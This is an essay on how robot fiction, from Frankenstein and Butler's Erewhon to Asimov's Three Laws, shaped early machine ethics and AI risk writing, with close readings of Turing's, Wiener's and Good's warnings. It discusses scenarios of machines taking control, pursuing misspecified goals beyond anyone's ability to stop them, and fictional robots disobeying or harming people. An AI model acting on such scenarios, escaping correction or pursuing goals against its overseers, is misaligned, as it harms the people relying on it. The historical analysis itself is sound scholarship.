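# How robot fiction shaped early machine ethics and AI risk writing

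## The stories and the research they reached

From the 1950s to about 2010, people who wrote about moral machines, or about machines that might escape human control, often drew on fiction. Many discussed the Three Laws of Robotics, ranked rules that the American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots in 1942. Others used older material, either rebellion stories, in which an artificial being turns on its makers, or literal-wish stories, in which a magical servant or device does exactly what somebody asked, with results nobody wanted. Researchers and critics still disagree about whether the stories made hard problems easier to see or drew attention to the wrong ones.

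### Frankenstein, Butler and R.U.R.

Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818. In the novel, a young scientist, Victor Frankenstein, assembles a body from parts of corpses, brings it to life and abandons it in disgust. The creature learns to read and speak, finds no place among people, and takes revenge on Frankenstein and his family. Barthelmess and Furbach (2014) point out in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* that nothing went wrong in making the creature, which turns violent because people reject it. The novel is also not a plain warning against science. Googe (2017) notes in *I Ought to be Thy Adam* that Frankenstein tells an ambitious explorer to seek a quiet life, then partly takes back the advice because "yet another may succeed".

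Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, extended the worry from a single creature to machines in general. His letter "Darwin among the Machines" appeared in a Christchurch newspaper on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*. As Taylor and Dorin summarise it in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Butler argued that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants, so people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat us kindly for as long as they needed us to feed, repair and breed them, but suggested that they might come to breed without help.

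Butler returned to the subject in three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). He suggested that machines already reproduce collectively, because they make other machines, and that people help them do so because each improvement is profitable. By then he feared the outcome, and thought a human race that relied on its machines might degenerate physically. In his account, people lose control gradually, through choices that each look sensible, rather than in a machine uprising.

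The robot uprising came with *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, published in 1920 and first performed in 1921. It gave English the word "robot", from the Czech word for forced labour. Čapek's robots are made of biochemical material and look like people. A factory produces them as cheap workers who have no feelings and cannot reproduce. A scientist there experiments with giving them pain and irritability, and they come to despise their masters and surround the factory. The people inside can bargain only with the secret formula for living matter, without which the robots will die out. In the end the robots destroy what is left of mankind.

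### Asimov's engineered robots

Asimov read science-fiction magazines as a teenager in the 1930s and grew tired of their robots. In *The Rest of the Robots*, Asimov (1964) recalled a stock plot, patterned on Frankenstein and Rossum, in which men built robots and the robots destroyed them. He saw it as a retelling of the Faust legend, in which a scholar seeks forbidden knowledge and suffers for it, and he disliked the moral. He granted that knowledge has dangers but thought people should use knowledge to guard against them, as they do when they put hilts on knives, banisters on stairs and safety valves on pressure cookers. He reasoned that a robot is another artifact, so its engineers would fit it with safeguards as complete as people could make them, but no more complete than that. His own robots would be "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". He called the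 fixed belief that robots must be deadly the "Frankenstein complex".

*Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death* (Brown, 2012) quotes a 1980 essay in which Asimov put the point more sharply. He wanted robots that were sympathetic "because they couldn't help it", not merely because they happened to be nice. On this view, a robot's safety and good nature both depend on how people build it.

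These are late recollections, and they simplify the history. In 1964 Asimov dated his first robot stories to 1940, the year the earliest of them, "Robbie", was published, while Brown dates the start to 1939. Asimov also had closer models than Faust. In May 1939 he met the brothers Earl and Otto Binder, who had just published a magazine story about a kindly, misunderstood robot. He admired the story and began "Robbie" three days after the meeting. He also conceded that useful, harmless robots go back to the *Iliad*, where golden maids help the smith-god walk. So the rebellion plot was common in 1940, but it was not the only robot plot. Asimov's contribution was to state the safeguards in words and then write a long run of stories about how they work.

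The wording of Asimov's Laws of Robotics came partly from John W. Campbell Jr., editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, which printed most of the early robot stories. In December 1940 Asimov brought him an idea about a telepathic robot. According to the historian Andrew Liptak in Kirkus Reviews, Campbell then described the rules such a robot would have to follow: it could not hurt a person, it had to obey orders, and it had to protect itself. Asimov credited him with the Laws. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, Campbell declined the credit, saying they were already implicit in Asimov's stories. The novelist Greg Bear gives a similar account in *All the Robots and Isaac Asimov*, in which Campbell hands over a finished set of rules and says he abstracted them from Asimov's work. A friend of Asimov's later proposed calling it a partnership, and Asimov gladly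 accepted.

Campbell had already written machine stories of his own. Taylor and Dorin describe two from the 1930s, neither of which contains a revolt. In the first, from 1932, people and intelligent machines live together peacefully until invaders arrive from another solar system. In the second, from 1935, a machine meets a people's every need, sees them decline under its care, and leaves so that they can learn to live without it.

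Asimov used the First Law alone in "Liar!" (May 1941). All three appeared together in "Runaround", in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding*. In order of rank:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", and it may not let one come to harm "through inaction".
2. A robot must carry out the orders that people give it, unless doing so would break the First Law.
3. A robot "must protect its own existence", unless that would mean breaking either of the other two.

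Much later, Asimov placed a Zeroth Law above these, under which a robot "may not harm humanity", nor "by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm". He stated it outright in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), though the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds it implied as early as 1950, in a story about vast machines that slightly harm individuals for the general good. As Bear explains, a robot may now harm a person if it judges that humanity will benefit, so much depends on the robot's judgement. Asimov acknowledged this difficulty in *Foundation and Earth* (1986), where the robot that follows the law admits that in practice it could never decide what counts as injury to humanity, because humanity is an abstraction.

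Asimov also used the Laws to produce plots. He wrote that they had just enough ambiguity to supply the conflicts he needed, and that, to his relief, he could always find a new angle in their sixty-one words. Many of the stories are about the trouble the Laws cause, though a reader who knows only the Laws may take them for a proposal.

### How the Laws fail in "Runaround"

*Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), the first story to set out all three Laws, is also one of the clearest cases of that trouble. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are on Mercury with failing equipment, and the sun will kill them unless they get selenium for repairs. Donovan tells their robot, Speedy, where to find a pool of selenium and to go and get it. Five hours later Speedy has not returned, and Donovan's tracking shows that it has circled the pool four times in two hours. When the men catch up with it, it staggers as if drunk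 and recites Gilbert and Sullivan.

Powell works out the cause. In the fictional "positronic" brain, each Law sets up a potential, a drive with a certain strength. An order normally outweighs self-protection, so a robot will walk into danger if told to. But Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so the makers strengthened its Third Law, and Donovan gave his order casually, so the Second Law's pull is weak. Carbon monoxide seeps from the ground near the pool and would corrode the robot's iron body. The danger grows as Speedy approaches, and at a certain distance the two drives cancel.

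Asimov gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose the order pulls the robot toward the pool with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 100/r², where r is its distance from the pool. The two balance when 4 = 100/r², at r = 5. The robot returns there from either side, because the push rises to 6.25 at r = 4 and falls to 1 at r = 10. A firmer order, with a pull of 25, moves the balance point to r = 2. If the edge of the pool is at r = 1, the robot still can't reach the selenium, and only an order stronger than 100 would get it there.

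This arithmetic determines only the distance. All points on the circle of radius 5 are equivalent, so Speedy can drift around it indefinitely. In Asimov's story, Powell attributes the robot's drunkenness to the balance itself, which throws half the paths in the robot's brain out of order.

Speedy takes no new orders in this state, so the men cannot strengthen the pull. Donovan suggests strengthening the push instead. Oxalic acid gives off carbon monoxide when heated, so they have their older robots throw jars of it behind Speedy. In the invented numbers, this is like raising the 100 to 400, which moves the balance from r = 5 to r = 10. Speedy backs away from the gas, towards the men, but returns to its old circle once the gas drifts off. Powell sees that this method can only shift the point of balance, and that they need something outside both rules.

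That leaves the First Law. Powell walks out into the sunlight, too far to get back alone, and calls for help. The old robot he rode out on was built never to move without a rider, but it comes after him and ignores his order to stop. Speedy hesitates, breaks out of the circle and carries him to the shade. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to bring back selenium "at all cost", and Speedy returns in forty-two minutes.

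In "Runaround," each Law works as its makers intended, yet Speedy fails to carry out an order. The makers had good reason to protect a costly machine, and Donovan had no reason to think a routine errand called for emphasis. These two choices produced a deadlock only when Speedy met a hazard that neither the makers nor Donovan had planned for. The story is not about rebellion, since Speedy turns on nobody, and it is not quite a literal-wish story, since the robot doesn't carry out the order at all.

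The plot also exposes a gap in the Laws as written, which don't specify whether a robot should rank them or weigh them against each other. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would go straight into the gas, because an order always outranks self-protection. But Asimov's robots give each Law a strength that varies with the situation, so a strong lower Law can balance a weak higher one. Only the First Law always overrides the others in the story. Anybody who wanted to build the Laws would have to choose between ranking and weighing. This is a real insight into rule-following machines, but a limited one. Because Asimov chose the hazard, the casual order and the rescue, the story can show that such a failure makes sense but not how often it would happen.

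### Three fields with different questions

AI risk writing, which argues that machines more capable than people could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, is the oldest of the three kinds of work in which these stories appear. Butler was a forerunner, but such writing about actual computers began with the mathematician Alan Turing, who mentioned Butler's *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture. The field gained an organisation of its own in 2000, when the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in the United States.

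Machine ethics is research on how to make machines themselves act ethically. The science journalist Mitchell Waldrop used the phrase in *AI Magazine* in 1987, when he suggested that intelligent machines might call for such an ethics, "in the spirit of Asimov's three laws of robotics". Researchers organised the field with a workshop paper in 2004 and a first symposium in autumn 2005. Robot ethics, which studies the duties of the people who design, sell and use robots, took shape at about the same time. Roboticists and philosophers held its first international symposium in Sanremo, Italy, in January 2004.

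If a robot reminds a patient to take her pills and she refuses, machine ethics deals with whether the robot should insist, tell her doctor or let the matter drop. Robot ethics covers whether a clinic may leave her alone with the robot and who is responsible for a missed dose. A writer on AI risk would instead ask about a far more capable successor, and whether anyone could still correct it or switch it off.

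The Laws don't fit neatly into any one of these divisions. They look like machine ethics because they are commands to a robot. But Asimov explained them as the equivalent of hilts and safety valves, protections that engineers owe to users, which is much closer to robot ethics. Two writers discussing "Asimov's Laws" can therefore be arguing about different things.

### Four ways a story can influence research

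Sometimes a story gives a person a motive to enter the field. The usual example is Joseph Engelberger, who built Unimate, the first industrial robot, in 1958. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article by the Australian information-technology consultant Roger Clarke (1993), quotes a report that Engelberger traced his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager. But *I, Robot* came out in 1950, when Engelberger, born in 1925, was already in his twenties. He may well have read the same stories in magazines during the 1940s, and he later asked Asimov to write the foreword to his robotics manual, so the influence is believable even if the detail is wrong. A letter or diary from the time would be better evidence of a motive, as would a decision that the person made differently because of the story. Even solid evidence of motive would be little guide to the work that followed,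 since Unimate, for example, was a programmable factory arm with nothing like Asimov's First Law built into it.

A story can also supply a question that a researcher then investigates by other means. Clarke openly treats the robot stories as a thought experiment that follows a design through to its consequences, and asks whether rules like the ones in them could reliably control real machines. He found many weaknesses. To show this kind of influence, one would look for specific features of the fiction in the research problem, such as the three ranked rules or the clause about inaction. One would also have to show that the problem was not already in the technical literature, which is harder because engineers were trying to stop machines from injuring their operators long before 1942.

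The Laws can also serve as a foil, a position that an author sets out in order to argue against it and present an alternative. Brown reports a 2004 example from Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute, who argued that any set of rules will contain conflicts and grey areas, and that designers should instead aim for a "friendly AI" that cares about humanity. A foil works when the author's alternative answers the specific faults found in the Laws. If the alternative would look the same without the Laws, the foil only serves to open the essay. A reader may also fairly ask whether anyone had seriously proposed using the Laws.

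In "Do We Need Asimov's Laws?", Barthelmess and Furbach answer no, because cars already brake for obstacles without having the Laws programmed into them. A page later, discussing armed drones, they suggest using the First Law as a rule for governments instead of an instruction to robots. The rule would forbid building or using robots that violate the First Law, much as a treaty forbids chemical weapons.

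Last, a story may only illustrate a point that the author reached by other means. An earlier paper or draft that makes the same argument without the story would be good evidence for this, as would an argument that loses nothing without the reference. An illustration may still do harm if readers remember the robot and forget the argument, but showing that this happens requires evidence about readers.

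A citation alone doesn't show what role a story played in a paper. The same reference to "Runaround" could appear in a paper that took its problem from Asimov, one that used him as a foil, or one that mentioned him only to enliven its first paragraph. Fiction that motivated an inventor often goes uncited, since a patent or a circuit diagram has no place for the novels its inventor read at fifteen. Nor does a citation establish that the author consulted the source. Barthelmess and Furbach call the writer "Peter Asimov" and date *R.U.R.* to 1924, and Brown calls the story "Roundabout". People make slips about books they know well, so these errors prove little about any one author. But the Laws are quoted so widely outside the stories that an author can state them correctly without having read any of the stories in which they go wrong.

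Brown claims that people would have discussed robot conduct even without Asimov, but that Asimov's Laws have shaped the discussion. Both claims are plausible, though he offers no evidence for either. Evidence for the first would be people who reached the same problems without the fiction. To test the second, one would have to compare their work with that of people who used the fiction, and see whether the two groups defined the problem differently or left out different things.

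## Turing, Wiener and Good: stories in the first warnings about machines, 1951–1965

Removing a story from an argument is one way to see what the story contributes. Three early warnings about computers suit this test because each author openly referred to fiction and also gave his own reasons. Alan Turing cited Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* in 1951. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener retold several tales of magic in 1960 and 1964. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, advised his readers to take science fiction seriously.

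### Turing and *Erewhon*

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) questioned the common claim that nobody can make a machine to think for them. He spent most of this radio talk on how one might do it, proposing to start with a fairly simple machine and educate it. The machine would record every remark it received or made and every move it played in games such as chess. Before each new choice, it would look up similar situations and how its earlier choices had turned out. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would teach it, using one key for pleasure and another for pain. Turing also wanted a random element in its choices, so that its training would not completely fix its behaviour.

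He left the consequences to the final paragraph. There he assumed, for the sake of argument, that such machines were possible, and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers".
2. The machines would not die.
3. They could talk to each other and so sharpen their wits.
4. At some stage, therefore, people should expect the machines to take control, in the way that Butler describes in *Erewhon*.

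The first three steps concern intelligence and the fourth concerns power, and Turing did not explain how one leads to the other. A chess champion can outthink the organisers of a tournament without ending up in charge of it. Butler had explained the link by describing how people grow more dependent on profitable machines. Turing may have expected his listeners to remember this, or he may have used a familiar title as shorthand. Either way, his argument needed a premise at this point, and he referred to a novel instead of stating one. Without Butler's account, his conclusion rests on the general idea that more intelligent beings end up in control.

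Turing needed Butler's argument to fill this gap more than he needed the novel, though. Butler's point about dependence is an ordinary claim about incentives, and anybody could argue for it using examples from factories and offices.

Turing also gave a version of the warning that doesn't mention Butler, in another BBC talk, broadcast on 15 May 1951. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, quotes its climax, where Turing said that even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by cutting their electricity when it mattered, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this to the theoretical possibility that the pig or the rat might overtake us, and thought that this humbling, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. This conclusion is weaker than that of the passage citing *Erewhon*, which ends with the machines taking over, because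 here people lose their pride but not necessarily their control.

Butler's novel may have influenced Turing long before he cited it. After his death, his mother published her recollection that he was particularly fond of it in his late teens, and her guess that it "possibly set him to think" about building an intelligent machine. Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence is better evidence, because it lists Butler's chapters on machines in its bibliography. Gonçalves also finds Butler's central idea, that machines are a kind of species that might overtake ours, in a report Turing wrote in 1948. But Turing didn't name Butler there, and a reader of Darwin could have reached the same idea independently.

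In June 1949 Turing told *The Times* that he saw no reason why machines should not eventually compete with the human intellect in every field. Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, wrote to the paper in protest, warning that people might have to guard themselves against hostile machines, as the Erewhonians did in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. When Turing told radio listeners in 1951 to expect what Butler had described, he may have been cheerfully accepting a comparison that his opponents had meant as a rebuke.

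### Was Turing joking?

Scholars have disagreed about how seriously to take that last sentence. Gonçalves reports that Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called the 1951 predictions "comic-strip stuff", while the philosopher Diane Proudfoot saw them as "gentle mockery", with a serious point, of people who panic about machines. Gonçalves reads the talks as satire aimed at intellectuals who would rather protect their position than think independently.

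In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, Turing divided the people who would work with a planned computer into masters, who would write its programs, and servants, who would feed it cards. He expected the computer to take over the work of both. But he said the masters might refuse to let it take theirs, and might surround what they did with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". He called this reaction a very real danger. He made the same joke in his 1951 talk, where he predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs, then reassured them that they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines.

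Turing is usually read as warning that humanity would lose control. Gonçalves argues that the losers would mainly be people whose standing depends on being cleverer than everyone else, and that Turing rather looked forward to their fall. Gonçalves even argues that Turing's machines, owned and taught by individuals, would have helped spread power more evenly. On this reading, the warning is closer to a promise, and the reference to *Erewhon* has a different effect, because Butler's novel was a satire and listeners who knew it would have expected a joke with a point.

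Calling the talk a satire is no reason to dismiss Turing's prediction, because Gonçalves thinks Turing really believed that such machines were possible. The evidence also doesn't limit Turing's target to intellectuals, and he could make fun of professors while still expecting machines to outdo everyone. In the May broadcast he used the phrase "as a species" and said the danger "can give us anxiety".

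### Wiener on speed and purpose

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) also began with Butler. Many people, he wrote, assumed that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and so dismissed Butler's prediction that machines might take control. Wiener thought this assumption was wrong, and his main example was a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM.

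The program scored each legal move by adding up several features of the resulting position, each multiplied by a weight. After a number of games it reviewed the record and changed the weights to favour the kinds of position that had led to wins. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener lists command of the board, mobility and number of pieces as features, with 10:3:2 and 9:4:4 as possible weights. A move that gained 2 units of command and nothing else would score 20 with the first set of weights and 18 with the second. A move that gained 1 of command, 1 of mobility and 2 of pieces would score 17 and 21, so changing from the first set to the second would make the program switch to this move. In such a case the programmer has written the rule for changing the weights but has not chosen the new weights or the new move.

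According to Wiener, such a program could beat the person who had written it after ten to twenty hours of play. He granted that people could probably understand anything a machine did if they had enough time. But they may understand it too late to act, just as a driver who takes too long to see what is happening will hit a wall before he brakes.

From this Wiener built an argument about purposes. People usually reach their goals by feedback, looking at partial results and changing course if they don't like them, so they can start with a vague or mistaken idea of what they want and do little harm. They lose the chance to make corrections when a machine acts too fast for anyone to follow, or when nobody can inspect it until it has finished. The machine works only towards the goal its makers specified, regardless of anything they left out, and any mistake in that goal affects the result uncorrected.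 Wiener concluded that before we use such a machine, we had better make certain that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener's plainest example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener gave no quantities, but if the factory made 10,000 bottles a day and sold 6,000, it would have 720,000 too many after 180 days. An owner who visited the warehouse once a month would have several chances to notice. If the factory ran ten times as fast, with the same goal and sales, it would pass that figure in eight days, and the monthly visit would come too late.

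Wiener worried most that militaries might use learning machines to decide when to fire nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. The machine would have to learn from war games and would pursue victory as their rules defined it. If those rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might win by the game's scoring even if the country did not survive. In *God and Golem, Inc.* Wiener added that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or Russia was toying with the idea. That was speculation, but his argument about scoring doesn't depend on it.

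### What the tales of magic add

Wiener told several stories about magic alongside his warning, though the warning doesn't depend on magic. One was Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". A lazy apprentice, alone in the house, uses a half-remembered spell to make a broom fetch water. The broom does the job well, but when the tub overflows, the boy doesn't know the words to stop it, and he nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener pointed out that a boy who had to search the master's library for the right spell might have drowned before he found it.

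In "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, a couple acquire a talisman that grants three wishes. They wish for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works tells them that the machinery has killed him and that the company is offering them £200. They wish for him to come back, hear knocking at the door, and use the last wish to send the ghost away. Wiener took the moral to be that magic gives people "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for".

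These two stories illustrate different faults. The apprentice's request for water was reasonable enough, but he had no way to stop the supply. The parents asked for £200 but left out a condition that any human helper would have understood. Wiener's factory owner makes both mistakes, since he sets the wrong target and finds out too late to stop. An engineer would treat these as separate problems, because a reliable off switch would have saved the apprentice but would have helped the parents only if they had known beforehand how the money would arrive.

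"The Monkey's Paw" also exaggerates the danger in one respect. In the story, a holy man enchanted the paw to punish people who defy fate and so teach them that it is foolish. The £200 could just as well have come from a forgotten debt as from the son's death. Wiener was careful about this when he drew the comparison, and wrote that the £200 will come "whether your son lives or dies". A machine that follows instructions literally doesn't take the son into account, but it doesn't aim to harm him either. How often this leads to disaster depends on how many of the ways to reach a goal are harmful. Wiener had good grounds for worry in the case of war, where a player can sacrifice cities to win. He would have needed more evidence for machines in general, and a horror story in which the worst always happens cannot provide it.

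One of Wiener's examples doesn't fit his claim that many tales assume magic to be literal-minded. He cited the fisherman and the genie from the *Arabian Nights*, but that genie is a powerful being who wants to do harm. After centuries in a jar he has sworn to kill whoever frees him, and the fisherman survives only by tricking him into climbing back inside.

The golem plays a smaller part in *God and Golem, Inc.* than the title suggests. Wiener's point about machines carrying out purposes literally comes from the wish stories. In Jewish legend, the golem is a clay figure that Rabbi Löw of Prague brings to life, and in some versions it runs out of control, a detail Wiener left out. He mentioned the rabbi in a discussion of sorcery, by which he meant the use of great powers for base purposes. On the last page he called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem, which stands for the human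 power to make things that act.

Wiener was similarly selective with *R.U.R.* He passed over the robots' uprising and used the play to warn about the wish for perfect obedience. Some managers, he wrote, dream of subordinates like the play's robots, who are efficient and obedient and never answer back. He called these people "gadget worshipers" and suspected that they also liked machines because they could blame a machine for a terrible decision.

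Wiener's argument does not depend on the tales. His examples of the bottle factory and the war game are enough to support it, and his practical conclusions don't need the tales either. Wiener said he would hate to be aboard for the first trial of an automatic car unless it had a handle that let him take over. He accepted failsafe devices, such as a pump that empties itself instead of exploding when it breaks, but only against dangers that people had already understood. For machine translation, he wanted a human expert to judge the output and teach the machine. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he was asked whether computers might get the upper hand. He replied, without mentioning a genie, that the danger was real and was essentially "intellectual laziness".

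### Samuel's reply

Samuel, whose program had given Wiener his best example, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he objected that a machine "is not a genie". He wrote that it has no will, doesn't work by magic and, apart from rare malfunctions, puts out only what has been put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer wrote. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must either believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion.

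Samuel's reply is a fair answer to part of Wiener's article. Wiener had compared machines to slaves and argued that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have controlled his less intelligent Roman master, and that the domination Butler foresaw would come nearer as machines improved. But a slave has wishes of his own before he meets his master, and Wiener didn't explain where a machine would get any.

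Samuel's reply does not answer the argument about purposes. The machine in the bottle factory has no will, and it causes damage precisely because it does what its program specifies. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions even describes how this happens. If somebody tells a machine to win a war game, sacrificing the machine's own side may be a subsidiary intention that follows, by the programmer's own rules, from the goal the programmer set. The programmer can write those rules without foreseeing the result.

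Samuel's checkers program had already shown that a program can play in ways its programmer did not foresee, even though "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true of its procedure. Wiener granted in 1964 that Samuel had, in one sense, built in all of the program's unexpected intelligence. But if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, Wiener argued, he should have had no trouble beating it, and for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently. Wiener added that Samuel was no expert at checkers and that he could win again after some instruction and practice.

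The stories probably made this exchange between Wiener and Samuel worse. Wiener had included a vengeful genie in an argument about specifications, so Samuel could rebut the genie without addressing the specifications. The wider public may have misunderstood Wiener in the same way. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper report about him with the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". One headline is little evidence of what readers thought, but it does show that an editor saw evil in an argument that was mostly about speed and badly chosen goals.

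Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the new field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two decades later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged his fears largely unjustified. He was commenting on a Wiener paper from the early 1950s, which he found more level-headed. In it, Wiener had called the dangers of machines "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than the result of an independent will, which is very close to the point he later made with the monkey's paw. In 1981 Samuel could fairly say that computers had done a great deal of good and that the disasters Wiener feared had not happened. But people had not yet given fast learning machines much power to act on their own, so Wiener's argument had hardly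 been tested.

### Good's "last invention"

Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* on a hopeful note, writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes this sentence along with the central passage. Much of the paper covers how the brain stores memory and meaning, because Good thought that people would have to understand the brain or human thought better before they could build the machine. He had given talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished the text in May 1964.

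The passage that made the paper famous is a few sentences long. Laid out step by step, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
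5. The first such machine is therefore the "last invention" that people will have to make, as long as it is "docile enough" to explain how they can control it.

Step 3 follows from the first two, but step 4 also requires an assumption about how large each improvement is. Suppose every machine designs a successor that is 50% more capable than itself. After ten generations, the newest machine is about 58 times as capable as the original. If instead each gain is half the size of the one before (50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on), the machines keep getting better for ever, but none reaches 2.4 times the capability of the original. Every machine in both series designs a better one, but only the first series produces an intelligence explosion. An account in Gizmodo calls Good's reasoning a simple and elegant proof, which is true only as far as step 3. To reach step 4, Good needed some reason to think that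 gains would not shrink quickly and that each generation would not take much longer to build than the last.

The condition in step 5 is also odd, because it assumes much of what Good wanted to secure. People are supposed to learn how to control the machine by asking it, but a machine that will honestly explain this is already under a good deal of control. A more generous reading is that a cooperative first machine could help people prepare for later ones. But the later machines are the ones that leave us far behind, and Good's condition covers only the first. By 1959 he was already describing an explosion of this kind, and he wrote more directly then that it might lead to utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

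Right after his condition about docility, Good remarked that it was curious how seldom people made "this point" outside science fiction, and that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. He named no story, and by "this point" he might have meant the intelligence explosion, the need for a docile machine, or both. Fiction had dealt with both. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes Wright's 1929 story "Automata", in which machines learn to design their own offspring and humanity dies out. But nothing shows that Good had read it, and rebellion stories were so common by the 1960s that he hardly needed a particular one in mind.

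Good was right that such warnings were rare outside science fiction, but there were some. Wiener had published his in *Science* five years before, although he was concerned with machines' purposes and speed rather than with machines that design their successors. Good's remark about science fiction comes after his conclusion, so his argument does not depend on it. In it, he acknowledged that storytellers had taken up a question his own colleagues had mostly left alone. That makes it better evidence of fiction's influence than Turing's reference to Butler, even though only Turing named a book.

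Good's best-known link with fiction came after his paper, when he advised the director Stanley Kubrick on supercomputers for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *I. J. Good*. The film appeared in 1968, so it cannot have shaped the paper. How much Good shaped the film is less clear. Its computer, HAL, kills members of its crew but never designs a better machine, so there is no intelligence explosion. Writers have since discussed the film and the paper together. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), for example, introduces superintelligence with Good's machine, Turing's warning and the "malign" HAL, all within a few lines. Kubrick or Arthur C. Clarke added the malice, which neither Good's nor Turing's warning required.

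### Two kinds of story, two kinds of problem

In rebellion stories, the created being's wants conflict with ours, and the plot is about which side is strong enough to rule. People who think about machines this way look for ways to keep power, such as an off switch, a docile temperament or a law of obedience. Literal-wish stories are about whether we asked for the right thing. The servant obeys throughout, so the remedies are to state the purpose better, watch what happens and keep a way of stopping it.

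Solving one problem can leave the other unsolved. A machine that always obeyed would prevent every robot uprising, but it would not save the sorcerer's apprentice from the flood. A machine that understood its owner's wishes perfectly would spare the parents in "The Monkey's Paw", but it would serve a dictator just as well, and other people would still have to ask who should give the orders.

Turing and Wiener both wrote about switching machines off, but they saw different difficulties. Turing mentioned cutting the power as a way to keep machines subservient, which implies a struggle for control. Wiener warned that even if the switch works and the machine does not resist, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". The operators would lack information, which a stronger switch could not supply. He compared their position to that of a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound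 but who falls over because he cannot feel how he is standing.

Good's condition is relevant to both problems, though he wrote only of docility. An entirely docile machine might still take questions literally and, if people asked how to keep it under control, truthfully answer that they should never turn it on.

Writers at the time and since have often treated the two kinds as one. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for *Fortune*, listed the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster as examples of one ancient fear, that man-made devices might overwhelm their makers. Forty years later, the historian Sungook Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) similarly presented Wiener's article as the moment when the domination by machines that Butler had imagined became a reality. That reading fits the passage about slaves. But Hong also summarised the nuclear war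 game, and correctly described machines that threaten human survival simply by following the rules of the game. Those machines dominate nobody, and would be just as dangerous if they all did exactly as they were told.

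## Engineers take up the Three Laws: Clarke, Weld and Etzioni, and Winfield

Asimov protected against harmful orders with a rule that outranked obedience. Wiener's bottle factory had no such rule, so it kept following its orders after they stopped making sense. In the 1990s a few computer scientists began to ask whether anyone could build a rule like Asimov's into a real machine.

### Clarke's list of faults

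Clarke looked for the answer in the stories. His article appeared in the engineering magazine *IEEE Computer* in December 1993 and January 1994, less than two years after Asimov died. He conceded that analysing a novelist's rules this way might seem unfair, but he thought roboticists and software developers knew the Laws so well that the Laws affected their work, "if only subconsciously". He grouped the stories by what goes wrong in them.

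One group concerns ambiguous words. In "Risk" (1955), a man orders a robot to pull a control bar towards itself "firmly". He means firmly for a human arm, but the robot is far stronger, so it bends the bar and ruins a hyperspace experiment. The word "human" is harder still to define. A manufacturer could define it by skin colour, height or accent, and a robot with that definition could injure everyone else without breaking the First Law. In *Robots and Empire*, two robots realise this and decide to count every member of the species as human.

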